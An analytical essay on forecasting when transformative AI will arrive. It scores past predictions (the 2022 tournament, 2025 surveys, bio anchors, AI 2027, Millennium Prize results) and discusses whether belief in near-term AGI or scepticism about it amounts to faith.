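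The Reflection rule partly supports him. Anyone who was confident in October that METR would find a large acceleration should already have shortened their timeline, but it was reasonable to be unsure. If Anthropic had an 80% chance of announcing a large speed-up when there was one and a 50% chance when there wasn't, its announcement would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. An outside inspection that is seven times more likely to report a large speed-up when there is one than when there isn't provides much stronger evidence. Someone who distrusted Anthropic and trusted METR could reasonably wait for METR's report and then revise their timeline substantially. But METR worked mostly from Anthropic's data, so they should not treat the report and the announcement as independent evidence.

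Despite his impatience, Mowshowitz ended up with a later date than the AI Futures Project, having started from a shorter timeline but revised it less. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. Tadepalli also thought people were revising too quickly, but because he believes the evidence is weaker than it looks, whereas Mowshowitz believes it had been available all along.

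### What 2027 could show

Some of these disagreements can be tested within a year. dprkay estimates from METR's graph that Anthropic's index is currently rising by about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year.

| What to observe in 2027 | Would favour the AI Futures Project | Would favour the sceptical readings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | It climbs well beyond 29 points a year | It stays near 29, as after a single improvement, or falls back towards 15 |
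| Computing power for experiments since 2025 | It grew at its usual rate | It grew much faster than usual, as Tadepalli expects |
| Anthropic staff, asked OpenAI's question with no AI as the alternative | They would give up most of their computing power to keep AI | They would give up perhaps a third |
| Open-ended work, such as designing evaluations | Human experts start to find the results useful | Index scores rise but this work hardly improves |
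| Competing companies | Those with the strongest internal models pull away | Those with weaker internal models keep up |

The figures for experiments would be especially useful because they would test an explanation of what has already happened. Anthropic may provide some of them. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how the company allocates its computing power and how much of its research AI performs. Anthropic estimates, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of that research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A share near 100% by the end of 2027 would be hard to reconcile with Tadepalli's view, provided people outside the company had checked the ratings.

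The index will be harder to interpret. Kinniment and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve, so a flatter line could mean that the tests have become too easy.

The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher would be the most decisive result. If a believer gives it a 70% chance in 2027 and a sceptic gives it 10%, its arrival that year would favour the believer by a factor of seven, and its absence would favour the sceptic by a factor of three. Failure to produce TED-AI by the end of 2027 would be weaker evidence. If the believer had given TED-AI a 50% chance and the sceptic 5%, the failure would favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.9.

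All these comparisons assume that companies keep developing AI at full speed. The AI Futures Project's forecast excludes a substantial deliberate slowdown, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has already called for the industry to pace itself. If companies did slow down in 2027, the lack of a superhuman AI researcher would be weak evidence about who had read METR's report correctly.

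## What scored forecasts show about each side

The dispute over METR's report will take at least a year to settle, but many older forecasts about AI can already be checked. They concern test scores, sales, mathematical proofs and jobs, so they can't directly show when transformative AI will arrive, but they do show who has been surprised so far and by what.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters hardly changed each other's minds. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the participants. They forecast 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025.

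The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had placed on four results in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
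| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters missed by more. Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because experts did worse on climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air by a factor of 60, and superforecasters by a factor of 32. In both fields, experts expected more of the technology than superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so the tournament gives no general reason to trust experts who are excited about their own field.

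Participants easily beat a sample of the educated public, but the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. "Nothing will change" would have been a very poor forecast of AI scores. The trend rule is harder to dismiss, because even the median of all participants' forecasts did not beat it, though that median was much more accurate than the typical individual. At least over two or three years, forecasters need a good reason to override a trend with their own judgement.

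### Forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 of them, recruited mostly through social media and the AI Digest's newsletter, answered a survey by the AI Digest. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. After the year ended, Epoch AI reviewed the respondents' forecasts with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

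| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
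| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of the median forecasts for benchmarks were close, but the forecast for revenue was far too low. Part of the error came from the question, which gave too low a starting figure because it relied on OpenAI's sales from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected sales to double or triple, which would have brought them to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure. Sales grew nearly fivefold. This underestimate counts against the common suspicion that enthusiasts exaggerate everything about AI, though they did overestimate how much the public would worry about it.

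Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant. A plausible reason, given by Epoch AI, is that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Mechanize co-founder Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, which a benchmark result alone can't settle.

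### Eighteen months of surprises

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared a wider set of forecasts, including those he made after joining the LEAP panel in August 2025, with what had happened.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026. Median LEAP expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
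| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

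Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were more bullish than most but still far too low. He did better on time horizons, where his forecast of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track in October. The only forecast he thought might prove too high was $225 billion in combined revenue for the frontier companies by the end of 2026.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Such a number will be wrong whichever trend holds, and a wide range covering both would have been more honest. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as the same amount of progress as a rise from 2% to 4%. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, the equivalent rise is from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

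Todd's review is less systematic than the tournament. He chose the forecasts himself, and he had already argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the result favours his own view. But he also scored his own forecasts and reported that some did badly. Like the institute, he concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and that AI experts were somewhat closer.

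One slow forecast can also be compared directly with a fast one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a podcast on which Nate Silver said AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. Cowen was clearly closer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. De Neufville, himself a forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

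### Mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest test, because mathematicians chose the problems long before anyone could train an AI system to solve them, and a computer can check a proof. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by the start of 2026 people had solved one.

| Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|
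| More than 1,000 published AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of this kind: median about 2054 |
| Median LEAP expert, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or gives substantial help: 60% by 2040 |
| Benjamin Todd | 7% by December 2027 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | One more Millennium problem solved by the end of 2026: 10% |

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. The company had used an unreleased model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems at once, with as many as 10,000 copies working together for about 88 hours. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any," according to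 The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, with Claude. His proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians verified it within a day using several checking programs, as Williams recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

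Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had already spent nearly a year on questions close to Navier–Stokes, using AI tools from both companies. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on drafts in their sessions. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's unpublished work, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its tools had improved its models. The answer affects who deserves the credit but makes little difference to the forecasts, since LEAP's question also covered substantial help from AI.

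The AI researchers' median of 2054 was 28 years too late, but this does not by itself refute their forecast, because that median leaves some chance of a solution in every earlier year. Spreading that chance evenly across the years gives about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. The same calculation can be applied to the LEAP experts' answers, starting from mid-2025.

| LEAP expert | Chance by 2040 | Implied chance by September 2026 |
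|---|---|---|
| Upper quartile | 81% | 13% |
| Median | 60% | 7% |
| Lower quartile | 30% | 3% |

The result was therefore unlikely by everyone's figures, and it favours the more confident quarter of experts over the more doubtful quarter by a factor of about four. These percentages are probably too high, since anyone who expected AI to improve steadily would have given the early years a lower probability. On the same assumption, the median expert's answer implies 14% by the end of 2027, twice what Todd gave. His general enthusiasm about AI did not help him here, because he had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

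The superforecasters' 10% was a better forecast than it looks after the Riemann proof, because it covered only the remaining three months of the year. That is equivalent to about 34% a year, far above any rate in the table. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI's help might come in 2050. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict AI's success in mathematics. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, though some bold predictions are likely to come true when many prominent people make them.

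How much this should change anyone's timeline depends on how similar mathematics is to other work. The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that solving the Riemann hypothesis was the result people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Williams takes that possibility seriously, but also suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Proofs also suit reinforcement learning because a program can check them. Sceptics who always thought mathematics was a special case can keep most of their timeline. Those who used to say that only a true general intelligence could solve a Millennium problem face a harder choice between bringing their dates forward and admitting that this was never a good test.

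### Dates that passed

Company leaders have missed their own deadlines. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had logged 11 prominent predictions and settled five. It judged four wrong and one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Among the misses, Elon Musk had said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code. The scientist Geoffrey Hinton had thought AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

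One correct prediction in five is a bad record, though five is a tiny sample and the site picks the most attention-grabbing claims. Todd is much kinder to the leaders, judging that they were only slightly too optimistic and that anyone who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Both verdicts can be right, because the website scores a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd treats it as a small error. Amodei made his prediction about code in March 2025, with a deadline of three to six months. Anthropic reported in September 2026, about a year after the deadline, that AI wrote more than 90% of the company's code, and many other companies are presumably further behind. Musk's claim was much further off, since no system in 2025 came close to outdoing every human at everything.

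Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on growth or employment by now. In late 2025 *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cited research that found small effects on employment overall, with some evidence of less entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI. This result favours neither side, because both expected it. Among believers, Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. The result does count against anyone who predicted mass unemployment by 2026.

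Much older predictions have a worse record. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third were for a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' predictions were hardly distinguishable from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. A prediction of "about twenty years" is not evidence for either side if people make it in every decade.

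This pattern no longer fits believers well, though sceptics often cite it against them. Demis Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is well short of the range. The LEAP experts' median forecast of 2050, which assumes that AGI comes this century, was 24 years away when they gave it, which is inside the range. The pattern Armstrong and Sotala found is therefore at least as much a reason to doubt the panel's date as to doubt Hassabis's, though it doesn't show that 2050 is wrong.

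### What became of biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020, the best-known forecast of its time, put the median date for AGI in the early 2050s. She estimated how much computation training an AGI would take by comparing it with quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs or all the computation done by animals' brains over evolution. She then estimated how fast AI developers' effective compute was growing and worked out when they would have enough.

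In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander draws on a review by John Crox to explain where Cotra's forecast went wrong. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, according to Epoch AI's data. She was roughly right about how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. Her main error was underestimating software progress, which made training about 3 times as efficient each year, rather than the 1.3 times or so she expected.

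A gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the size Alexander mentions, shows how much this matters:

*12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 22 years*

*12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 12 years*

Correcting the software figure alone would bring the first answer down to 13 years. Cotra based that figure mainly on a single study of image recognition, then lowered it because she thought progress on a transformative system would be slower. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that weakness at the time, but only as an aside while making a different criticism.

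A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had got the software figure right, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable. Alexander replies that hers was the only real study available, which left her little freedom. The commenter answers that in 2022, when Cotra brought her median forward to 2040, she made about five changes to the model, and none was simply to raise the software figure. Those changes show that the model had room for an earlier date, but they don't show that social pressure produced the original one.

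It is also too early to call the forecast a failure, because the early 2050s are still a quarter of a century away, but one of its inputs was wrong. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of the model, it gave 2030. Alexander counts this in the model's favour because it matches what people now expect, but that match does not show that the model is right. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* objects that the amount of computation AGI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can be sure she did until somebody trains an AGI. Today's models do rule out her lowest estimates, since they can already do most tasks that take a person a few seconds and they are not AGI.

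### How *AI 2027* is doing

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to score because it gives figures for almost every month. In it, AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%.

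| Measure in 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of year | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June | October |

Two of the scenario's own authors assigned these grades, which depend on debatable choices. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66% in February, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. Progress in time horizons almost exactly matched the pace of the model behind the scenario, but was only two-thirds as fast as a curve the group had published by mistake.

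A pace of 70% to 90% is still remarkable for a scenario that many people thought absurd. If that pace continued, coding would be fully automated between March and October 2027, and superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and spring 2029. But most of the predictions that have come due are ordinary ones about benchmarks, revenue and spending on computers. The most controversial claim, that superintelligence would follow within a year of automated coding, hasn't been tested yet, so someone could accept every grade so far and still reject it.

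### How much the scores can tell us

The tournament's experts gave the four AI results between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If we treat each group as a single forecaster and the results as independent, we can multiply the ratios:

*2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65*

If the four results were independent, someone who began with even odds on which group understood AI better would then be 98% sure that it was the experts. But all four were raised by the same cause, which was that language models improved faster than expected. If they amount to a single observation, the ratio is closer to 3, and the same person should be only about 75% sure. Todd's list has the same weakness, since most of the misses on it reflect the faster progress that began in 2024.

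The choice of questions also favours believers. Forecasters need questions that will soon have a clear answer, so they ask about benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. People also tend to write questions about tests that models fail now but might soon pass, where scores are likely to rise quickly. Few people ask when AI will be able to run a building site, because no one has a way to score it. Forecasts of slower-moving things, such as growth and employment, have mostly been right so far, and including more questions about them would make sceptics look better.

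It seems right to move the LEAP panel's AGI forecast somewhat earlier, because the panelists gave it in spring 2026, before that autumn's developments in mathematics. Large surveys of AI researchers have shifted earlier before. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task came forward by 13 years between two surveys a year apart. If AI progress has been twice as fast as experts expected, a full correction for past errors would shrink the panel's 24 years to AGI to 12, and 2050 would become 2038. That may be too large a correction, because the panelists had already seen many of the past surprises and may have allowed for them. LEAP's definition of AGI also requires a commercial product, and the record of underestimation is shorter for commercial use.

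Accuracy on short-term questions also doesn't guarantee good judgement about distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the tournament participants' accuracy by 2025 and the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100. Those forecasts concerned disasters rather than arrival dates, but a date for AGI is similarly remote and even harder to define. The same problem has come up with AI systems that make forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander says that these systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that researchers still have to learn how much worse they do on unusual ones.

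One of the tournament's open questions, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, comes closer to the main dispute. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1.

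## When a forecast becomes a matter of faith

A forecaster can be badly wrong and still be reasonable if they change their mind when the results come in. Sceptics often say that believers in transformative AI would never do this, and that their belief is religious. Believers say much the same of sceptics who find a new objection after every success. To judge either accusation, we need a definition of faith that doesn't assume faith is unreasonable.

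### Committing before the evidence is in

The philosopher Lara Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, defines faith by what people do. Someone has faith in a claim if they take a risk on it and would rather commit now than look at more evidence first. In her example, Ann and Erin are both 90% sure that Dan can keep a secret. Ann tells him hers straight away, while Erin asks a third person about him before telling him hers. They start with the same confidence and both tell Dan, but only Ann shows faith in him.

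*Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence* (Buchak, 2017) adds that a person with faith would stay committed to a claim even after receiving some evidence against it. The person must also be uncertain of the claim, care whether it is true and feel positively about it. That last condition excludes people who expect AGI soon and dread it. Without it, a person has a faith-like commitment when they hold a belief, or act on it, in a way that no longer depends on further evidence.

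Buchak thinks such commitment can be rational, and uses a business decision to explain when. Mary is 90% sure that her colleague Andy is honest, but he is under investigation for fraud. Going into business with him is worth 9 to her if he is innocent and −1 if he is guilty, while a safer partner, Bob, is worth 7 either way. There is a 12% chance that the investigators will find Andy guilty, which would lower Mary's confidence to 83%. If she goes by averages, choosing Andy now is worth:

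*0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8*

After a guilty verdict, Andy would still be worth 7.3 to her, which is more than Bob is. The verdict can't change her choice, so she gains nothing by waiting for it and may lose something.

Buchak also considers a more cautious Mary, who gives extra weight to bad outcomes. By Buchak's formula, she values choosing Andy now at 7.1, waiting for the verdict at 7.05 and choosing Bob at 7. A guilty verdict would make her switch to Bob, but it would probably be mistaken, so she does slightly better by committing in advance. Buchak acknowledges that this treatment of risk is more controversial than the usual theory, under which free evidence never makes a decision worse.

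In both versions, Mary's confidence still has to fall to 83% if the verdict goes against Andy. Buchak defends sticking to a course of action rather than to a probability. In Why Evolution Is True's *Lara Buchak replies* (2013), she adds that faith is rational only if a person has enough confidence to begin with, and that nobody should "manufacture" that confidence when the evidence doesn't support it.

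A company that wants to build AGI is in a similar position to Mary, since it has to order chips and power stations years before it knows whether its methods will work. It may be right to press on after a disappointing model, because a long project that stopped at every setback would never finish. But if the model really was disappointing, the chief executive should still push the AGI forecast back a little. Heavy spending therefore does little to show that people have stopped listening to the evidence, and a forecast that never changes is a better sign of it.

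### What faith can be confused with

Someone with a strong prior may triple their odds in response to evidence and still seem immovable, because the change may add only a few percentage points to their probability. They have updated by the same factor as anyone else who read the evidence the same way, whereas someone with a faith-like belief would not.

Trust in a model also differs from faith. A forecaster may rely on the steady doubling of time horizons because it has predicted new results well so far. That trust becomes faith-like only if the forecaster would keep relying on the trend after its predictions failed. Hope need not affect a probability, since a researcher can long for AGI by 2030 and still give it a 5% chance.

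Loyalty to a group is harder to tell apart from faith. The philosopher William James thought that most convictions come from the people around us. "Our faith is faith in some one else's faith," he said in his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*. A loyal member's forecast does change, but only when the group's does. Following well-informed colleagues is often sensible, but if fifty people at a company all expect AGI by 2029 because three of them worked it out, an outsider should count three opinions rather than fifty.

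### Believing beyond the evidence

James was answering the English mathematician William Clifford. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) describes a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe, but talks himself out of his doubts and sincerely believes it is safe when it sails. The ship sinks and everyone aboard drowns. Clifford thinks the owner is guilty of their deaths, and would have been just as wrong if the ship had arrived safely, because he "had no right to believe" on the evidence he had. By this standard, someone who guesses AGI's date correctly for bad reasons deserves no credit.

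Clifford says it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, but he also says we often have a duty to act on probabilities, partly because acting is how we get better evidence. A forecaster who uses probabilities can follow his rule and still hold a view about AGI, as long as their confidence matches the evidence. For example, evidence too weak to justify a forecast of 95% can still justify one of 30%.

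James replied that we sometimes have to choose without enough evidence. He meant choices that are "live" (both answers seem possible), "forced" (we can't avoid choosing) and "momentous" (the chance may not come again). He thought our feelings may, and must, settle such a choice when the evidence can't, because leaving the question open also risks missing the truth.

Whether AGI will arrive by 2035 is a live and momentous question for many people, but nobody is forced to answer yes or no, because they can answer 30%. A decision that depends on the answer may be forced, though. A student choosing a degree this year can't wait until 2035 to find out which jobs will be left. James's argument may help the student decide what to do, but it doesn't justify raising the forecast from 30% to 90%. He also thought it a great mistake to treat any opinion as beyond correction.

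James accused Clifford of calling the evidence for Christianity insufficient when he had really decided that the evidence against it was sufficient. Sceptics about AI can make the same mistake if they say that nobody has shown AGI to be near but are already certain that it is far off, because that certainty also needs evidence.

### The fideism charge

The best-known philosophical version of the charge against believers comes from Selmer Bringsjord, who works on AI and logic at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Bringsjord and Bringsjord, in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, set out the argument in a 2011 abstract, and a longer version appeared the next year with Paul Bello as a third author. Fideism is the view that people should believe certain things without evidence, or even against it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

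1. The claim that the Singularity will come within about a century is "weighty" and "unseen", like the claims of a religion.
2. There are three views of what should support belief in such a claim: rationalism asks for a proof or a good deductive argument, empiricism asks that we perceive the thing directly, and fideism asks for neither.
3. The abstract arguments for the Singularity fail.
4. What we can perceive counts against it, since a bright toddler puts any computer to shame at conversation.
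5. Belief in the Singularity is therefore fideistic, and has no place in science or engineering.

The second step leaves out most of the reasoning that forecasters do. Oceanographers can't prove or observe how high the sea will be in 2100, but they have evidence about it from past measurements and an understanding of what causes the change. Bringsjord and Bringsjord allow for weaker forms of rationalism and empiricism, which might accept this sort of evidence. But they would then have to show that the evidence for the Singularity is weak, not just that it falls short of proof.

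The third step is partly right, because Chalmers's argument depends on premises that people can reasonably doubt, as Thorstad showed for the step to superintelligence. But a premise can be uncertain and still be probable. Bringsjord has separately argued that the Singularity is impossible, because a computer can't create a machine more powerful than any ordinary computer. Chalmers answers that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class of computing machine, so that class could include machines far more capable than humans.

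The fourth step has held up worst. In 2011 a toddler could converse better than any machine. Today's language models converse fluently in many languages, and AI has settled two of the Millennium Prize Problems. On the comparison Bringsjord and Bringsjord chose, what we can perceive now favours the believer. A sceptic can still make a different comparison, since the toddler learned to talk from far less data, which may matter a great deal. Even in 2011, the original comparison was weak evidence about a whole century. Chalmers made this point to another critic, saying that the gap between existing AI and human ability cast doubt on forecasts of years or perhaps decades, but not centuries.

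The charge is also narrow, because someone can expect transformative AI without expecting a Singularity. It fits a person who is certain of the Singularity, cannot say why and never looks for reasons to doubt it. Vinge, replying to the longer version, was happy to admit that some people involved were a little fideistic. He argued that without such entrepreneurs there would be fewer failures but also fewer innovations. His defence is close to Buchak's, and both apply to what people build rather than the dates they predict.

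Sceptics, like believers, can hold firm views without arguing for them. Chalmers counted about seven wholehearted sceptics among the 26 responses to his paper, and thought only three of them had engaged with his argument in detail. He was judging his own critics, so others might have counted differently.

### Apocalyptic themes

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes a different claim about where these ideas come from. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) examines popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Kurzweil. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) lists four features that these books share with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The books divide the world into mind and body. They describe people as suffering from this division, because bodies learn slowly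 and die. They promise a glorious new world, and new bodies to live in it, with machines taking the place of the angelic bodies of scripture.

Geraci supports this with a comparison to Japan. In Shinto and Buddhist thought, a manufactured object can be sacred, and popular writing about robots there tends to present them as companions rather than as a way for humans to escape their bodies. If engineers in two countries have similar machines but expect different futures, the machines alone don't explain their expectations.

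Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, finds a more recent parallel in the American evangelical writer Hal Lindsey, who argued in 1970 that the events of the end times could take place within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. Kurzweil also expects a transformed universe to arrive in stages, beginning within a generation. Cole-Turner still sees profound differences between the two men's views.

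These comparisons seem fair to the books they describe, but they don't show that anyone's forecast is wrong. Geraci says his argument holds whether or not the predictions are accurate. An idea can have a religious origin and still be true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed an early version of the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the theory because it sounded like Genesis. Radio astronomers later found the radiation the theory predicted.

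The origin of a belief matters when people treat the belief itself as evidence. If a culture would produce excited talk of a coming transformation whether or not one was coming, the talk has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate. Geraci gives us a reason to discount bestsellers and the general mood in Silicon Valley, but not test results or checked proofs. Many forecasts also lack his four features. The LEAP panel, for example, defines AGI in terms of professional tasks and running costs, with no promise of new bodies.

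### When prophecy fails

People who compare believers to a sect often expect them to become more fervent when their predictions fail. The idea comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. Flying saucers were to rescue the faithful. According to the book, when neither flood nor saucers came, the members who had waited together kept their belief and began eagerly seeking converts, which they had hardly done before. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas, which new converts would ease by making the belief feel more credible.

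In 2025 Thomas Kelly published *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, an article based on newly unsealed papers from the study. He found that the group had been seeking converts well before the date, and that most members gave up the belief soon afterwards. The researchers had also interfered. Riecken let the group treat him as a spiritual authority, and observers invented psychic messages. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims were false and that its authors knew it.

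Some belief did survive the failure, as Martin herself went on receiving messages for decades under another name. But the case can no longer support a general rule that failed predictions strengthen belief, and it was always weak evidence for one because it involved only a few dozen people, some of them undercover psychologists. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported on a larger group that had spent 42 days in shelters waiting for a nuclear war. Its members kept their faith but did not seek converts.

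The Panacea Society, which Geraci and Robinson describe, shows how a group can avoid disappointment. Its members gathered in Bedford, England, from 1919 to wait for the return of Jesus. They believed that a sealed box of prophecies held the secret of lasting peace, and asked the bishops of England to come and open it. The bishops ignored them, and the box is still unopened. The last member died in 2012, after waiting most of her life. Nothing that happened in those 93 years could count against the members' beliefs, because no one had set a date or looked inside the box.

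Most AI forecasters have risked much more embarrassment than that. But a forecast of AGI "eventually" is as protected as the box, and so is a sceptic's claim that AGI needs a missing idea that may take any length of time to find.

### Four tests for both sides

We can't see whether a forecaster is open to evidence, so we have to judge from how they behave over time. We can look at whether they say in advance what would count against their forecasts, revise them in both directions, keep their definitions fixed, and make new predictions when they revise.

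The last test comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who pointed out in a 1970 essay that scientists rarely drop a theory when one prediction fails. They keep the core and change an auxiliary assumption. Lakatos called such a change progressive if it predicts something new and at least some of the new predictions come true, and degenerating if it only explains away what people already know.

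Astronomers twice defended Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet. When Uranus strayed from the path the theory predicted, they worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Proposing Vulcan was reasonable, but it would have become unreasonable to keep inventing new reasons why no one could see it.

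Revising in both directions is also less simple than it sounds. Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, joked that the Singularity was ten years away and always would be (Shermer (2012), in *In the Year 9595*, was mocking forecasts that never come due). But an honest forecaster can sound like this. Suppose someone gives AGI a 6.7% chance each year:

*(1 − 0.067)^10 = 0.5*

A forecaster might put the median arrival of AGI ten years away and, after a year with no AGI and no other news, still say ten years. Every revision moves the predicted date later, until AGI arrives and the wait drops to zero. Many small delays can balance one large move to an earlier date, so a series of delays doesn't prove that the forecaster is biased.

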